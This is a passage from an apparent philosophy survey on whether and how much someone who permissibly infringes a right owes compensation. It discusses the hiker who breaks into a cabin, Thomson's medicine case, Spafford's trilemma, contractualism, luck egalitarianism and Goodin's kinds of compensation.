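On the narrow principle, the hiker acquires a new duty when she breaks the window, which needs explaining. On the wide principle, she was always under a duty either to do no harm or to pay for it. Since she has harmed the owner and can't undo that, paying is the only way left to comply. If she pays, she hasn't breached the duty, so her survival doesn't have to outweigh it. A hiker who could pay but doesn't is in breach, as is a vandal who doesn't pay. This duty is the counterpart of Thomson's complex right.

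If paying is to count as a real way of complying with the wide-scope duty to refrain or pay, that duty must be a duty in its own right, not just a logical consequence of a duty not to harm. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed that, on the usual logic of obligation, a person who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it, even though burning it would not do what the person ought to do. In the same way, a duty not to harm the owner implies a duty either not to harm him or to sing him a song. An account of the duty to refrain or pay should therefore explain why people have it, and why paying satisfies it but singing does not.

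A more damaging difficulty is that some people pay generously and still seem to have wronged the owner. Lomasky imagines a company, Rachel's Rescue Service, that builds mountain shelters which open with a credit card. It charges about ten times the cost of repairing the damage from a break-in at a private cabin, though its profits are only normal for the area. A hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard finds a shelter and a private cabin side by side. She can afford the shelter, but she breaks into the cabin and later pays its owner three times the damage. She has spent less than a third of Rachel's fee, and the owner is better off than if she had never come. Lomasky thinks she has still wronged him, because she could have saved herself without going against anyone's rights. He is just as critical of a man who hikes only when the forecast is bad, for the thrill, and has now broken into his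 forty-third cabin after paying generously for the other forty-two.

Both of them comply with a wide-scope duty either not to harm or to compensate. A defender of Bedke's view could say that they also had a plain duty not to harm the owner, which they breached without justification. That seems right, but then the hiker in Feinberg's blizzard had the plain duty too, and justifiably infringed it. The theory would again include infringements, and the wide-scope duty would explain only why she has to pay. Alternatively, the defender could let the wide-scope duty replace the plain one only in an emergency, much as Gaus does with liability rights, but that is a form of specificationism.

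### Who gained from the break-in

Perhaps the hiker has to pay because the cabin served her ends and not its owner's. Lomasky describes people as project pursuers, each committed to ends of their own. You have no reason to care about my projects as I do, but each of us has a reason to want others to leave us room for our own. On his theory, rights are the terms on which we leave each other that room. Nobody has reason to respect them when doing so would leave them unable to pursue any projects at all, which is why the hiker may break in. Once the storm is over, she and the owner again each have reason to respect what belongs to the other, and Lomasky thinks she may then have to compensate the owner for what she took.

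Spafford reconstructs a simpler argument that does not depend on this theory of rights. To decide who should bear the cost of an act, we should ask whose projects it advanced. Breaking into the cabin advanced only the hiker's. It would be unfair for her to keep the benefit while the owner bears the cost, even if she had infringed no right. Spafford finds this principle plausible but denies that it supports the compensation thesis.

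He objects that the person who infringes a right often gains nothing by it. In a variant of his computer-glitch case, the recipient of the false email acts to benefit both its supposed sender and a third person, but only the third person benefits. The principle then puts the cost on the third person, or perhaps on the third person and the supposed sender, but not on the recipient, who infringed a claim. In the medicine case, it likewise puts the cost on the child or his family. Eggert's *Compensating beneficiaries* accepts this kind of result in general, holding that when someone permissibly infringes a right, the victim may be owed compensation, but not necessarily by the infringer.

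A defender of Lomasky could reply that the rescuers did have a project, to save the child, and that the drug advanced it even though they are no better off. But Spafford, following Lomasky, defines a project as an end that someone is committed to through a long-term plan that structures her life. Saving strangers may be such a project for a mountain-rescue volunteer, but it is not one for a passer-by who breaks open a box one afternoon. It would be strange if only the volunteer owed the owner for the drug.

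Spafford also argues that, if justice requires equality, the hiker doesn't keep the benefit for herself. Suppose two people start out equal, and one of them blamelessly does something that produces a benefit worth y and causes the other a loss of x, where y is greater than x. An egalitarian would use the benefit to cover the loss and then divide the remainder equally, so that each ends up ahead by (y − x)/2. If the benefit is 20 and the loss is 6, each is 7 better off. The person who bore the loss has already got it back, and a further payment of 6 would make the two unequal again. This argument works only for people who accept that kind of equality, and it fits the cabin case badly because the hiker's gain is her life, which she can't share with the owner.

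An imaginary bargain might also connect the payment with the benefit. If the hiker had been able to telephone, the owner would almost certainly have let her in for a reasonable sum, so perhaps she is paying the price they would have agreed. Lomasky gives three objections. First, someone who buys a chair may burn it without infringing anyone's right, so the hiker's payment would be a purchase price, not compensation. Second, hypothetical agreement does not entitle anyone to act. Even if you would gladly let me paint a moustache on your portrait of Kant for ten thousand dollars, I may not pay the money into your account and start painting. Third, the hiker does not need the owner's agreement, real or hypothetical. She may go in even if he has put a sign on the door forbidding anyone to enter, including during a blizzard.

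In *Compensation for Permissible Harm*, Steel (2026) proposes that people owe compensation as fair payment for an exceptional permission to use someone else's resources in a way that causes harm. He rejects the popular view that they owe it because they permissibly infringed a right. The payment does not depend on a bargain with the owner, and his sign makes no difference because the permission was never his to refuse. The rescuers owe compensation even though they gained nothing, since they were the ones who used the drug. Ordinarily, a person who wants another's property needs the owner's consent and must pay the price he asks. In an emergency she can do without his consent, but it does not follow that she should have the property for free.

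The proposal depends on what "fair" means and on what counts as using someone's resources. On a strict reading, Thomson's trolley driver does not use the man he kills, so he owes the heirs nothing, as Thomson believed. But someone who fires at the tank doesn't use the child tied to it either, and Feinberg thought that this killing did create a debt. A looser reading that covers the child would need a way to exclude the man on the track.

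### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists justify duties by asking what people could agree to. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it goes against any principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. Alm (2008), in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation*, interprets this through what Scanlon calls the Complaint Model. Each person's complaint against a principle must concern its effects on that person, and someone can reasonably reject a principle if there is an alternative to which nobody else has as strong a complaint as theirs. Complaints belong to general standpoints, such as that of cabin owners, rather than to particular individuals. Scanlon does not fully accept the model, but Alm thinks Scanlon's theory is hard to apply precisely without it.

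Three possible principles for the cabin case are that hikers must stay out, that they may enter if they pay for the damage, and that they may enter without paying. Hikers have an overwhelming complaint against the first, because some of them would die. The choice between the other two is much closer. Payment only moves the loss from one person to the other, so a hiker and an owner who are equally rich have equally strong complaints about bearing it. A contractualist could favor payment because hikers decide when to go into the mountains and can save up for accidents, whereas an owner who is away for the winter can do little to prevent a break-in. This argument gives hikers a duty to pay, but not obviously for the whole window.

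Alm's objection to Scanlon's theory concerns the size of the payment. He argues that the theory cannot give an adequate account, or at least one that matches our practices, of either the duty to return benefits or the duty to compensate for harms. His argument about benefits starts from an example of Henry Sidgwick's, in which a poor man pulls a rich man out of the water. The rich man need not pay as much as he would have given for his life, but half a crown would be stingy, even if it amply repaid the effort. His payment should be in proportion to the value of what the poor man did, though nobody has found a formula for it.

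Alm thinks a contractualist would be drawn to a principle he calls Equal Gain, under which someone who receives a benefit should repay it until both people have gained equally overall. Each person's gain is what they received minus what they gave up to help the other. If one person gives up 10 units of well-being to provide 20, and the other gives up 1 unit to provide 20 in return, their net gains are 10 and 19, so the second person has not yet done enough. Alm allows that any exact principle of reciprocity may have counterexamples, but he objects to the rationale behind Equal Gain. It describes a fair deal between two traders who may be indifferent to each other, and its natural slogan is "Why should you get more out of it than I do?" A grateful person thinks about how much the other did for her, and hardly about whether they have gained equally.

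The same difficulty arises for the hiker. Suppose that surviving is worth 1,000 units to her and the owner loses 10 from the damage. To equalise their net gains, she would have to give him 505, leaving each with a net gain of 495. If we ignore her survival and equalise only the losses from the break-in, she would have to give him 5. Most people who think she owes compensation think the amount should depend on the damage, which was 10, and should not be higher if her life was happier.

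A contractualist can reply that Scanlon allows people to take some entitlements for granted while they assess a principle. When we ask what we owe to the needy, we assume that our resources are ours, and the needy cannot complain merely that they are not free to take them. If we assume in the same way that the owner is entitled to a cabin with an intact window, then 10 units is what it takes to restore what he is entitled to, and there is no reason to choose 5 or 505 instead. But we get this right answer only because we have assumed that his entitlement still counts against a hiker who was permitted to break the window, and anyone who doubts the debt will doubt that too. Alm says Scanlon's brief account of these background assumptions raises more questions than it answers.

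### Three test cases

A good account of the hiker's debt should also give believable answers about people who differ from her in a particular respect. Lomasky describes a doughnut shop owner who invents a better recipe and drives his rival into bankruptcy. He causes a large loss and gains from it, but he owes the rival nothing. Two familiar cases also test the account: the hiker who only sits on the cabin floor and damages nothing, and the rescuers in the medicine case, who gain nothing.

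| Source of the debt | Doughnut seller | Hiker who does no damage | Rescuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something in the original duty continues | Owes nothing if the rival had no right to his customers | Owes no money | Owe compensation |
| Duty not to harm or to compensate | Owes nothing if competition is not a harm of the relevant kind | Owes nothing | Owe compensation |
| Benefit | Owes compensation, unless the principle is narrower | Owes nothing | Owe nothing; the child or his family may |
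| Fair payment for permission | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owe compensation |
| Principles nobody could reasonably reject | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Unclear |

The doughnut seller is a serious problem for the argument from benefit. He has advanced his own projects, and his rival has borne the cost. Spafford called the principle plausible even where nobody infringes a right, but the seller infringes no right, and the principle wrongly implies that he owes his rival compensation. Its defenders could limit it to people who benefit from something that belongs to another. The seller used only his own recipe, so he would owe nothing. But then ownership would explain much of the duty to pay, and the argument would no longer be an alternative to one that starts from the owner's rights.

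Gardner's version of continuity has a milder form of the same problem. The rival's bankruptcy was surely some reason not to sell better doughnuts, and that reason still exists. To avoid concluding that the seller owes compensation, defenders have to count only the reasons that support duties, and we have no general duty to protect our competitors' profits. Bedke, who sets out to explain why some harms create a duty to compensate and others don't, also has to exclude this case, because a principle about harm in general would require every successful business to compensate its rivals. Contractualists find the case easiest. Sellers and customers would both have strong complaints against a principle that made people pay for offering better goods, and a shopkeeper who fails under free competition had the same chance to succeed as everyone else.

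Someone can owe payment for permission to use property even if they do no damage, just as a tenant who leaves the flat spotless still owes rent. If the hiker is paying for the use of the cabin, as on Steel's account, one would expect her to owe a few nights' rent even if she broke nothing. Steel avoids this by tying the payment to harmful use, but it is then less clear why fairness requires payment for the permission only when there is harm.

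A person can have a complaint against someone even without suffering any damage. In another of Lomasky's stories, someone tries to sabotage a doughnut shop by tipping oat bran into the batter, but customers worried about their cholesterol flock to the shop. Lomasky thinks that the owner still has a complaint, and that it would not be improper to make the saboteur pay punitive damages. However, the saboteur acted wrongly, unlike the hiker on the cabin floor.

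The right answer about the rescuers is less certain than the other two answers, so their case is the weakest test. It is difficult for the contractualist because the rescuers can object to paying for a benefit that went entirely to someone else, while the owner can object that he was not even there. If the child's family can pay, their complaint may be weaker than either of these. People who share the reluctance of Thomson's kind-hearted students will not mind that the argument from benefit does not make the rescuers pay. But if the child is a penniless orphan, that argument leaves the owner with nobody to ask for payment, and then it matters a great deal whether the rescuers owe him anything for breaking open his box.

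## How much is owed and who should pay it

Thomson (1977) proposes that the rescuers in the medicine case owe the owner only enough to reduce his loss to what each of them pays. Her argument starts from the example of a state with eleven people. If a community can keep someone alive without burdening its members much, it would be indecent not to, so they must do it. Saving him is then like any other project that citizens must carry out together, and fairness requires them to share the burden. In the medicine case, therefore, neither the rescuers nor the owner may leave the other to bear the whole expense of saving the child.

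This is why Thomson avoided the word "compensation". A person who is owed compensation can complain if he has to bear some of the loss himself, as people sharing a cost expect to do.

### Five shares of $1,000

Suppose the box and the drug cost $1,000 and there are four rescuers. Under full compensation, the rescuers pay the owner $1,000, or $250 each. Under Thomson's proposal, the owner and the four rescuers bear $200 each, so the rescuers pay him $800. More generally, under her proposal, n rescuers who cause a loss of L together owe the owner nL/(n + 1), and he bears L/(n + 1).

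A lone rescuer would therefore owe only $500, while nineteen rescuers would owe $950 between them. This is odd for the owner, who loses the same box and the same drug either way. It also gives the rescuers a reason to bring more people, since adding a fifth rescuer who only holds the torch would reduce everyone's share from $200 to about $167.

The rescuers' own expenses should count too. If they spend $200 on a taxi to the hospital, saving the child costs $1,200 in all and each person's share is $240. The owner then gets back $760, so he has put $40 towards the taxi. That makes sense if he is helping to pay for a rescue, but not if the rescuers are compensating him for his box.

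It is also unclear what makes shares equal. Thomson wrote of everyone paying the same amount in the medicine case. She was equally content with a proportional tax in the state of eleven, where the two people with plenty of the drug would supply nearly all of it. If the owner of the box is six times as rich as each rescuer, proportional shares would be $600 for him and $100 for each of them, and he would get back only $400. Thomson stressed that people in all her cases were redistributing things to meet a need, and not just to reduce inequality. This explains why people should share the burden, but it doesn't settle in what proportions they should share it.

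Defenders of full compensation also need an argument for their figure. Spafford points out that an infringement may explain why someone owes something, but not, by itself, why she owes $1,000 rather than $5. He thinks most rights theorists would add that the victim is entitled to be as well off as he would have been without the infringement, perhaps excluding unforeseeable losses. Lomasky, in Chapman's summary, held that even a justified invasion of the owner's rights upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore. A payment of $800 would presumably restore only part of that balance.

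Thomson's argument for sharing the cost starts from a need that a community has to meet, so it is stronger for the rescuers than for the hiker. The hiker needed the cabin during the storm, but a week later she can probably pay for the window herself, and then no burden is left to share. If she and the owner still count as two people sharing the cost of keeping her alive, she owes him for only half the damage, which few people would accept. Thomson wrote in 1990 that if someone breaks her nose, he ought, other things being equal, to pay her medical costs. She had no reason to propose sharing those costs, since breaking her nose meets nobody's need.

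### The child's family and the whole village

If the hiker should pay in full because she can afford to meet her own need, then perhaps a family that can afford the drug should pay in full for the child. Under a rule that the beneficiary pays, the child or his family would likewise owe the full $1,000, and the rescuers and the owner would pay nothing. This rule fits Lomasky's argument from benefit, but a small child has no money, and it is not obvious that his parents are the ones who benefited. His godmother may be just as overjoyed that he is alive, and nobody would send her the bill. The parents seem to owe the money because they had a duty to provide for the child, whether or not they benefited from someone else doing so.

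Other people may also have had a duty to help the person in need. Preda (2015), in *Are There Any Conflicts of Rights?*, adapts the story of Jean Valjean from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* so that he steals a loaf for a hungry stranger, Aditi, instead of his sister's children. Preda argues that if Aditi has a general right to food, everyone, including the baker, has a duty to help provide it. When Valjean takes the loaf, he enforces a duty the baker already had, so he doesn't infringe the baker's rights.

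Spafford reports a proposal of Preda's for certain cases where enforcing one claim unavoidably infringes another. Under it, everyone who had a duty to fulfill the enforced claim should share the cost of the infringement. Suppose that the child had a right to the drug and that all 100 adults in his village, including his parents, the rescuers and the owner, had a duty to help him get it. Each should then bear $10.

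| Rule | Owner receives | Each rescuer pays | Child's family pays | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuers compensate in full | $1,000 | $250 | $0 | $0 |
| Owner and rescuers share equally | $800 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Beneficiary pays | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Everyone with a duty to help shares | $990 | $10 | $10 per parent | $10 |

If the group is large enough, the owner gets back almost everything, and the remaining dispute is over who should pay him. Preda's group is also less arbitrary than Thomson's. Thomson's owner and four rescuers form a group only because of what happened on his porch, whereas Preda's villagers all had a duty to the child before anyone touched the box.

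The proposal depends on the child having a right to help. Preda does not try to show that there are general rights of this kind, and Thomson's argument relies only on the weaker claim that it would be indecent to let the child die. The proposal is also less favorable to the owner of the box than the payment alone suggests. In a note, Preda assumes without argument that a baker who was present and refused to help would himself be liable to pay compensation and to face punishment.

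A village can collect $10 from each adult through a tax. Without one, the owner would have to ask 99 people for the money, many of whom might refuse, and he and the rescuers would soon be arguing about the $1,000 again. The person who must pay the owner need not be the one who bears the cost in the end. The rescuers could owe him $1,000 immediately and have a claim to recover it from the family or the village. The compensation thesis does not rule out a duty to reimburse them. If the child is an orphan and the villagers are stingy, the rescuers may never get their money back, but unlike the owner, they chose to get involved.

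### Innocent mistakes

The rescuers and the hiker know whose property they are breaking. Spafford's main argument against the compensation thesis concerns people who have been misled. One received the false email that a computer glitch sent. The other is a stranger in a case Spafford adapts from Jeff McMahan. A woman's identical twin is a well-known mass murderer who, without the woman's knowledge, is on a killing spree. The innocent woman's car breaks down, and she walks up to the stranger to ask for help. The stranger has seen the twin's picture on the news and knocks the woman unconscious before she can speak.

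Spafford thinks that neither the recipient nor the stranger is to blame. By this he means that the evidence each had, together with any evidence she ought to have gathered, suggested that she was acting permissibly. The recipient could have telephoned to check, but he does not think she was negligent in trusting an email. He then argues that three claims, each plausible in itself, cannot all be true of these cases:

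1. The recipient and the stranger wrong their victims.
2. The compensation thesis is true, so each of them must pay for what her victim lost.
3. Making a blameless person bear this cost is unfair, and the unfairness rules out any theory of rights that requires it.

He calls this a trilemma, because we have to give up one of the three. Anyone who denies that the victims were wronged has to explain why they had no right against what happened. They did not consent to it, and they did nothing that could forfeit a right, since the glitch and the twin were responsible for all the misleading evidence. A specificationist could say that everyone's rights have an exception for convincing emails, but then the recipient would have acted permissibly, and Spafford thinks she didn't. People who hold that a reasonable mistake can justify an act, and not only excuse it, will be less sure that she acted wrongly.

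The claims conflict less sharply than they seem to. Spafford defines the compensation thesis as requiring the infringer to compensate for at least part of the loss, but the unfairness he identifies lies in making her bear all of it. If the recipient of the email paid half, she would meet the thesis's requirement without bearing the full cost. The trilemma is therefore a stronger objection to the view that infringers owe full compensation than to the thesis itself.

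### Who should bear the cost of a mistake

Jorgensen (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives a reason to accept that blameless people must sometimes pay. She thinks that when people reasonably but wrongly believe somebody has consented to something, the person who seemed to consent should sometimes bear the loss. In one example, Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand in a way everyone else there understands as a bid. Unless the auctioneer can see that she is confused, he may treat her as having bid, because a useful practice would break down if newcomers could ignore it. Holding people to such signals is fair only if they can avoid giving them without too much trouble. By the same reasoning, a cabin owner who leaves up an old "Walkers welcome" sign should perhaps tolerate some walkers.

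In the remaining cases, someone had good reason to believe that another person had consented, but the other person had done nothing that counted as consent. If only culpable people have to pay, the victims bear the losses from these mistakes. Jorgensen thinks this is less fair than requiring the people who made the mistakes to pay. Bad social conventions can make some people much more likely than others to be misread. If they also have to bear the losses, they are less secure than everyone else, and the only justification anyone could offer them is that other people are more prone to trespass against them. Jorgensen thinks they can reject this justification. Her case for making the mistaken person pay is stronger if that person benefited from the mistake and the victim did not. She compares the payment to what a careless person owes in a civil case, and does not recommend criminal penalties.

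Spafford mentions in defence of Jorgensen's view that the infringer at least made a choice that led to the cost, whereas the victim did nothing to bring it about. But he thinks Jorgensen overlooks the option of splitting the cost equally between them. Since neither is to blame, he thinks it would be arbitrary to make either bear all of it. If two people blamelessly infringe the same victim's claims, he thinks all three should share the cost of both infringements equally.

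Some arithmetic shows how much this last step matters. Suppose that ten people, misled by the same bad convention, each cost one woman $100.

- If she bears the cost of their mistakes, she loses $1,000 and they lose nothing.
- If each of them pays for his own mistake, they lose $100 each and she loses nothing.
- If each of them splits the cost of his own mistake with her, they lose $50 each and she loses $500.
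- If all eleven people pool the costs, everyone loses about $91.

Splitting each loss in half still leaves the woman with a loss ten times as large as anyone else's, which is what Jorgensen objected to. Pooling removes the inequality, but it resembles an insurance scheme more than a debt, because each of the ten then has to help pay for nine mistakes he had nothing to do with.

Jorgensen also argues that making the infringers pay would teach them something. A person brought up with a bad convention does not realise that it misleads her, and nobody will change the convention while they pay nothing for their mistakes. Spafford replies that nobody knows whether paying has this effect, and that having to apologise might teach at least as much, because a person can pay a bill without understanding what she did wrong. That seems right about one person who has made one mistake, but it is less convincing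 about a whole society, where a habit may persist because people pay so little for the mistakes it causes.

### Luck egalitarianism

Spafford supports equal splitting with luck egalitarianism, a theory of distributive justice which holds that inequality is just only if it corresponds to certain choices by the people who are worse off. Spafford calls these choices "sanctionable", though they need not be wrong. On some versions of the theory, a person who buys risky shares and loses her money has made a sanctionable choice, and she cannot ask luckier people to make up the difference.

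Spafford illustrates the theory with three people whom coyotes have bitten, leaving them in pain that no treatment can relieve. Each has a neighbour whose life is otherwise equally good. The first was a baby, alone for a moment on the front step. If the injury leaves her x units worse off in well-being, or in whatever else ought to be equal, and n people are otherwise equally well off, each should bear x/n. If she and her neighbour are the only two, the neighbour should transfer enough to leave both of them x/2 worse off than if there had been no attack. The second was bitten while wrestling a coyote for fun, and her neighbour owes her nothing. The third went for a run in a safe part of town, where a coyote that had just escaped from a zoo leapt out of a bush. She chose to go running, but Spafford thinks leaving her to bear the loss alone would be as unfair as leaving the baby to bear hers.

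He concludes that people should bear a cost alone only if they are to blame for it, and that nobody is to blame for a cost she could not have foreseen. The recipient of the false email is therefore in the same position as the runner, and should not have to bear more of the cost than anyone else. But according to the compensation thesis, she alone has to pay. So anyone who accepts the thesis has to reject this kind of luck egalitarianism, which Spafford regards as a serious drawback. He says this will not trouble libertarians or others who already reject luck egalitarianism.

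Some luck egalitarians could also resist the argument by saying that acting on an email is a gamble, and that people should bear the costs of their own gambles. Spafford answers that this would be too harsh on the runner, who also took a tiny risk. But the runner hurt only herself. Even if her neighbours should help her with her bad luck, it doesn't follow that a neighbour injured by her run should pay for half of his own injury. Spafford considers the view that a blameless person must bear the cost alone if she has infringed somebody's right, but he calls this arbitrary unless someone can explain why rights make the difference.

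Many theorists of tort law distinguish distributive justice, which concerns people's overall shares, from corrective justice, which concerns what one person has done to another. Jules Coleman holds that corrective justice imposes a duty only on the wrongdoer, while distributive justice can impose duties on others, such as the state. Spafford accepts the distinction but replies that the two kinds of principle can still conflict, since both have implications for how much people should end up with. He is right, but it does not follow that the distributive principle should take priority. However, these theorists usually say that corrective justice applies only to wrongful interference, so their view supports the claim of the victim of the false email, whom somebody wronged, more than that of the cabin's owner, whom nobody wronged.

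Equal splitting also assumes, as Spafford says explicitly, that the two people were equally well off to begin with. Suppose instead that the cabin owner was born rich and the hiker was born poor. The broken window makes them slightly more equal, so a luck egalitarian has no reason to make her pay for any of it, and may well think that he should give her money. If their positions were reversed, she may owe him much more than the price of a window. In both cases the amount owed depends very little on the price of the glass, so this approach doesn't settle what the owner can charge for the window, though it may be how a just society would distribute wealth.

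### A hiker who knows what she is breaking

Probably neither of Spafford's arguments shows that the hiker owes less than the full cost. The trilemma relies on a feeling that it would be unfair to make the infringer pay, which comes from the misleading evidence. Nobody misled the hiker. She can see the window and has a fair idea of what a new one costs, and few people think it would be unfair to ask her for the money. She also doesn't wrong the owner, whereas the recipient and the stranger do wrong their victims. The trilemma may refute the compensation thesis as a claim about every infringement, but the hiker would still owe a debt under a narrower thesis about people who knowingly infringe a right.

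Spafford offers his argument as a principled reason for the exceptions that Thomson and the philosopher Danny Frederick made for blameless infringers. But the recipient of the email is blameless because she had misleading evidence, whereas the hiker is blameless because she was justified. An exception for everyone who is blameless would cancel the hiker's debt, even though her case is the one that made the thesis attractive. Limiting the exception to people who were reasonably mistaken would preserve her debt.

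Whether the luck egalitarian argument for sharing the cost applies to the hiker depends on which choices count as sanctionable. In this argument, Spafford prefers a test of blame. The hiker is not to blame for the damage, so she and the owner should share the cost, however clearly she foresaw it. But he also says that the argument would work if the test were only whether the person could have foreseen the cost. On that test, a luck egalitarian could make the hiker pay for everything. Spafford takes the rest of his account from Jens Damgaard Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen, who hold that a choice is sanctionable if it produces less total advantage than another choice the person could have made. The hiker's only alternative was to freeze to death, which would have been far worse in total than a broken window. So if the damage comes to $1,000 and nobody else is involved, she owes $500 on the tests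 of blame and total advantage, and may owe $1,000 on the test of foreseeability.

A luck egalitarian would also ask why the hiker was on the mountain. If she ignored a storm warning, she resembles the coyote wrestler and should pay for all the damage. If no forecaster saw the blizzard coming, she resembles the runner. This partly supports the contractualist's point that hikers choose when to go into the mountains, but only for hikers who took a real risk. The rescuers did nothing to put the child in danger, so they would share the cost, although, like the hiker, they know what they are breaking. Under the compensation thesis, the owner can charge the careless hiker and the careful one the same amount, which seems closer to what most people think.

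There is also a practical case for the full price. Suppose the hiker needs a little more firewood and can burn either her own wooden snowshoes, worth $60, or the owner's chair, worth $100. If she must pay for the whole chair, she has a reason to burn the snowshoes. If she must pay for only half of it, the chair costs her $50, so she saves $10 by causing the larger loss. A luck egalitarian can reply that choosing the chair would itself be sanctionable, or that the owner should also bear half the cost of the snowshoes. But either reply requires the hiker and the owner to establish afterwards what else she could have burned.

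### Harm that she could not foresee

Peter Vallentyne, in *Responsibility and Compensation Rights*, limits the debt in another way, according to which harms the infringer was responsible for as an agent. This depends partly on whether she could have foreseen that her free choices would cause them. Someone who is responsible in this sense for violating a right, for instance because she did it knowingly, owes compensation for all the harm that results. Someone who infringed a right but did nothing wrong, or could not reasonably have known that she was doing wrong, owes compensation only for the harm she was responsible for. Vallentyne develops and motivates this position but does not try to defend it fully.

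Suppose a new window costs $200. After the hiker leaves, snow blows in through the broken pane and ruins a $20,000 stamp collection the owner had hidden under the floorboards. On Vallentyne's view, the hiker owes $200, while a burglar who broke the same pane would owe $20,200. This fits the idea that the hiker and the vandal owe the same sum for the same window, but lets their debts differ when something unexpected happens. It also suits the medicine case. The rescuers should pay the full $1,000 if the box and the drug looked worth about that much, but not $30,000 if the plain tin turns out to be a rare antique.

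Vallentyne would have the hiker pay the cabin owner the full cost of the window, because the hiker could foresee it, whereas equal splitting would cover only half. In Spafford's version of the false email case, the recipient had no evidence that she would impose a cost on anyone, so she would owe the victim nothing under Vallentyne's limit. Spafford would have her pay half.

The case of the mistaken twin is harder because the stranger could foresee that knocking the woman unconscious would hurt her, but not that the woman had a right against being hurt. If foreseeing the injury is enough, the stranger must pay the woman's medical bills. If she also had to foresee that the injury would infringe a right, she owes nothing. Vallentyne (2011), in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, discusses attackers of this sort, who have every reason to believe that they are acting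 permissibly but are wrong. He thinks the force people may use against such an attacker depends partly on how responsible the attacker is for the harm. The stranger's responsibility would therefore affect both how much force the woman could have used to defend herself and how much money she could claim afterwards.

Vallentyne's limit leaves the owner with the loss of his stamps, although he never put anyone else at risk. Jorgensen's complaint applies here too, since it seems unfair for the owner to pay for another person's emergency. But if the hiker had to bear half of that loss, she would owe $10,000 for stamps she had no reason to think were there, and spreading it over the whole community would require something like a public insurance scheme. The owner knew where the stamps were and could have insured them. Ronald Dworkin, one of the best-known luck egalitarians, thought it matters whether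 a person had turned down a chance to insure against a loss. An owner who turned down that chance has a much weaker complaint about the stamps than about the window.

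## Losses that payment cannot make good

The owner of the stamps could have insured them and used the money to buy other stamps. Insurance is little use to a man who has lost the last remaining photograph of his dead mother. In Thomson's example, burning such a photograph is the only way to save somebody's life. She contrasts it with a toothpick that means nothing to its owner, and supposes that people could save a life by snapping it. The toothpick's owner refuses out of sheer contrariness, and Thomson thinks the rescuers may snap it anyway. But she also thinks they must leave an immensely valued possession alone, which implies that they may not burn the photograph against its owner's wishes, though she knows that some people would.

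### Too precious, or impossible to repay

Thomson considers two explanations of the difference between the toothpick and photograph cases. She prefers the explanation that the son's right is more stringent than the toothpick owner's because he values the photograph so much, and that saving a life does not override it. The other explanation is that the two rights are equally stringent and saving a life overrides both, but burning the photograph would violate the son's complex right to reimbursement. Anyone could replace the toothpick, but nobody could pay the son "a meaningful part" of what the photograph was worth to him.

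Thomson prefers the first explanation because of her view of where rights originate. She thinks the source of rights would be very obscure if their stringency did not depend on how much the holder cares. If it does, we can understand why the right to life is more stringent than the right not to have one's arm broken, which is in turn more stringent than most property rights. One would expect this if rights arise from people's interests. Thomson concedes that this is no argument for the thesis, and that a full statement of it would have to allow for irrational preferences and for preferences that somebody has immorally instilled.

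The rescuer's wealth matters on the second explanation but not on the first. Suppose that the only way to save a child is to smash a vase that its owner would not sell for less than $2 million. If the first explanation is correct, the owner's attachment makes his right too stringent for one life to override, so nobody may smash the vase. If the second is correct, the only obstacle is that the owner must be able to get his money, so a billionaire may smash it but an ordinary passer-by may not. The second explanation has some appeal, because an owner who gets his $2 million has much less to complain about. But it also implies, strangely, that the passer-by has to let the child die because he is not rich.

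### Rescuers who cannot pay

On the second explanation, then, people act permissibly only if they can pay. This is the wrong result for the penniless hiker, who would have to stay out in the blizzard while a hiker with savings could break the same $200 pane.

A defender of the second explanation can reply that a sufficiently grave need, such as the hiker's, overrides the complex right too. The defender must then explain why the need to save a life can override the owner's right to repayment for his window but not the son's right to repayment for his photograph. The natural answer is that the photograph matters far more to the son than the window does to the owner, which is the first explanation applied to the complex right instead of the simple one.

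Another reply distinguishes a debtor who has no money from a loss that no amount of money would repair. Ellen Frankel Paul, in a note to her chapter in Chapman's collection, points out that if someone injures you and then dies leaving no estate, you still have a right to compensation in theory, though you will never receive it. The cabin owner has a better chance of being paid, since the hiker may find work next year or her sister may pay for the window. So perhaps the condition is only that somebody could in principle make the loss good. This would let both the penniless hiker and the passer-by go ahead, and still protect the photograph.

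Killing is a harder case for the revised condition. Thomson imagines a villain who threatens to kill five people unless you kill a man called Charles. She thinks you may not kill him, even though five violations of the right not to be killed are worse than one. The condition forbids it too, since nobody can repay a dead man. But it also forbids turning the runaway trolley away from the five people on the track, which most people would allow, and firing at the tank with the child tied to it, which Feinberg thought was justified. And it seems to misidentify what is wrong with killing Charles, since someone who was sure that God would make it up to Charles in heaven would be no more entitled to kill him.

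Stringency alone does not solve this problem either. Charles presumably values his life as much as the man on the track values his, and five lives are at stake in both cases. Anyone who thinks you may turn the trolley but may not kill Charles has to appeal to something else, such as the difference between redirecting a threat and carrying out a villain's demand.

### Other means and other ends

Goodin's *Theories of compensation* (2010, first published in 1989) better explains what money cannot do for the son. Compensating someone means giving him the equivalent of what he lost, but Goodin distinguishes two kinds of equivalent. Means-replacing compensation gives a person other means to the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost one. Ends-displacing compensation gives him something that serves different ends but leaves him as well off overall. Goodin's example is an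 all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved. A good enough cruise may leave the mourner as well off as before, but "differently off".

Welfare economists tend to ignore this distinction. If a person ranks two bundles of goods equally, it does not matter to these economists which one he gets. Goodin replies that compensation justifies a policy only by removing objections to how the policy distributes gains and losses. Both kinds of compensation can answer the objection that one person has lost so that others may gain. But ends-displacing compensation does not answer the objection that somebody has forced the person to give up some of his projects and take up others. Goodin thinks this makes the person's life less coherent and fails to respect his autonomy. It is no defence that the person would have accepted the exchange, as in the case of the moustache on Lomasky's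 portrait of Kant.

A person can value something highly without wanting money in place of it. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of losing a breast to cancer from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Paying that much to cut the risk by 5 percentage points implies that she values the breast at $100,000. If insurers offer $20 of cover for each dollar of premium, she could insure it for that amount with another $5,000. But she may rationally insure only her medical expenses, because the money would not give her back what she had lost.

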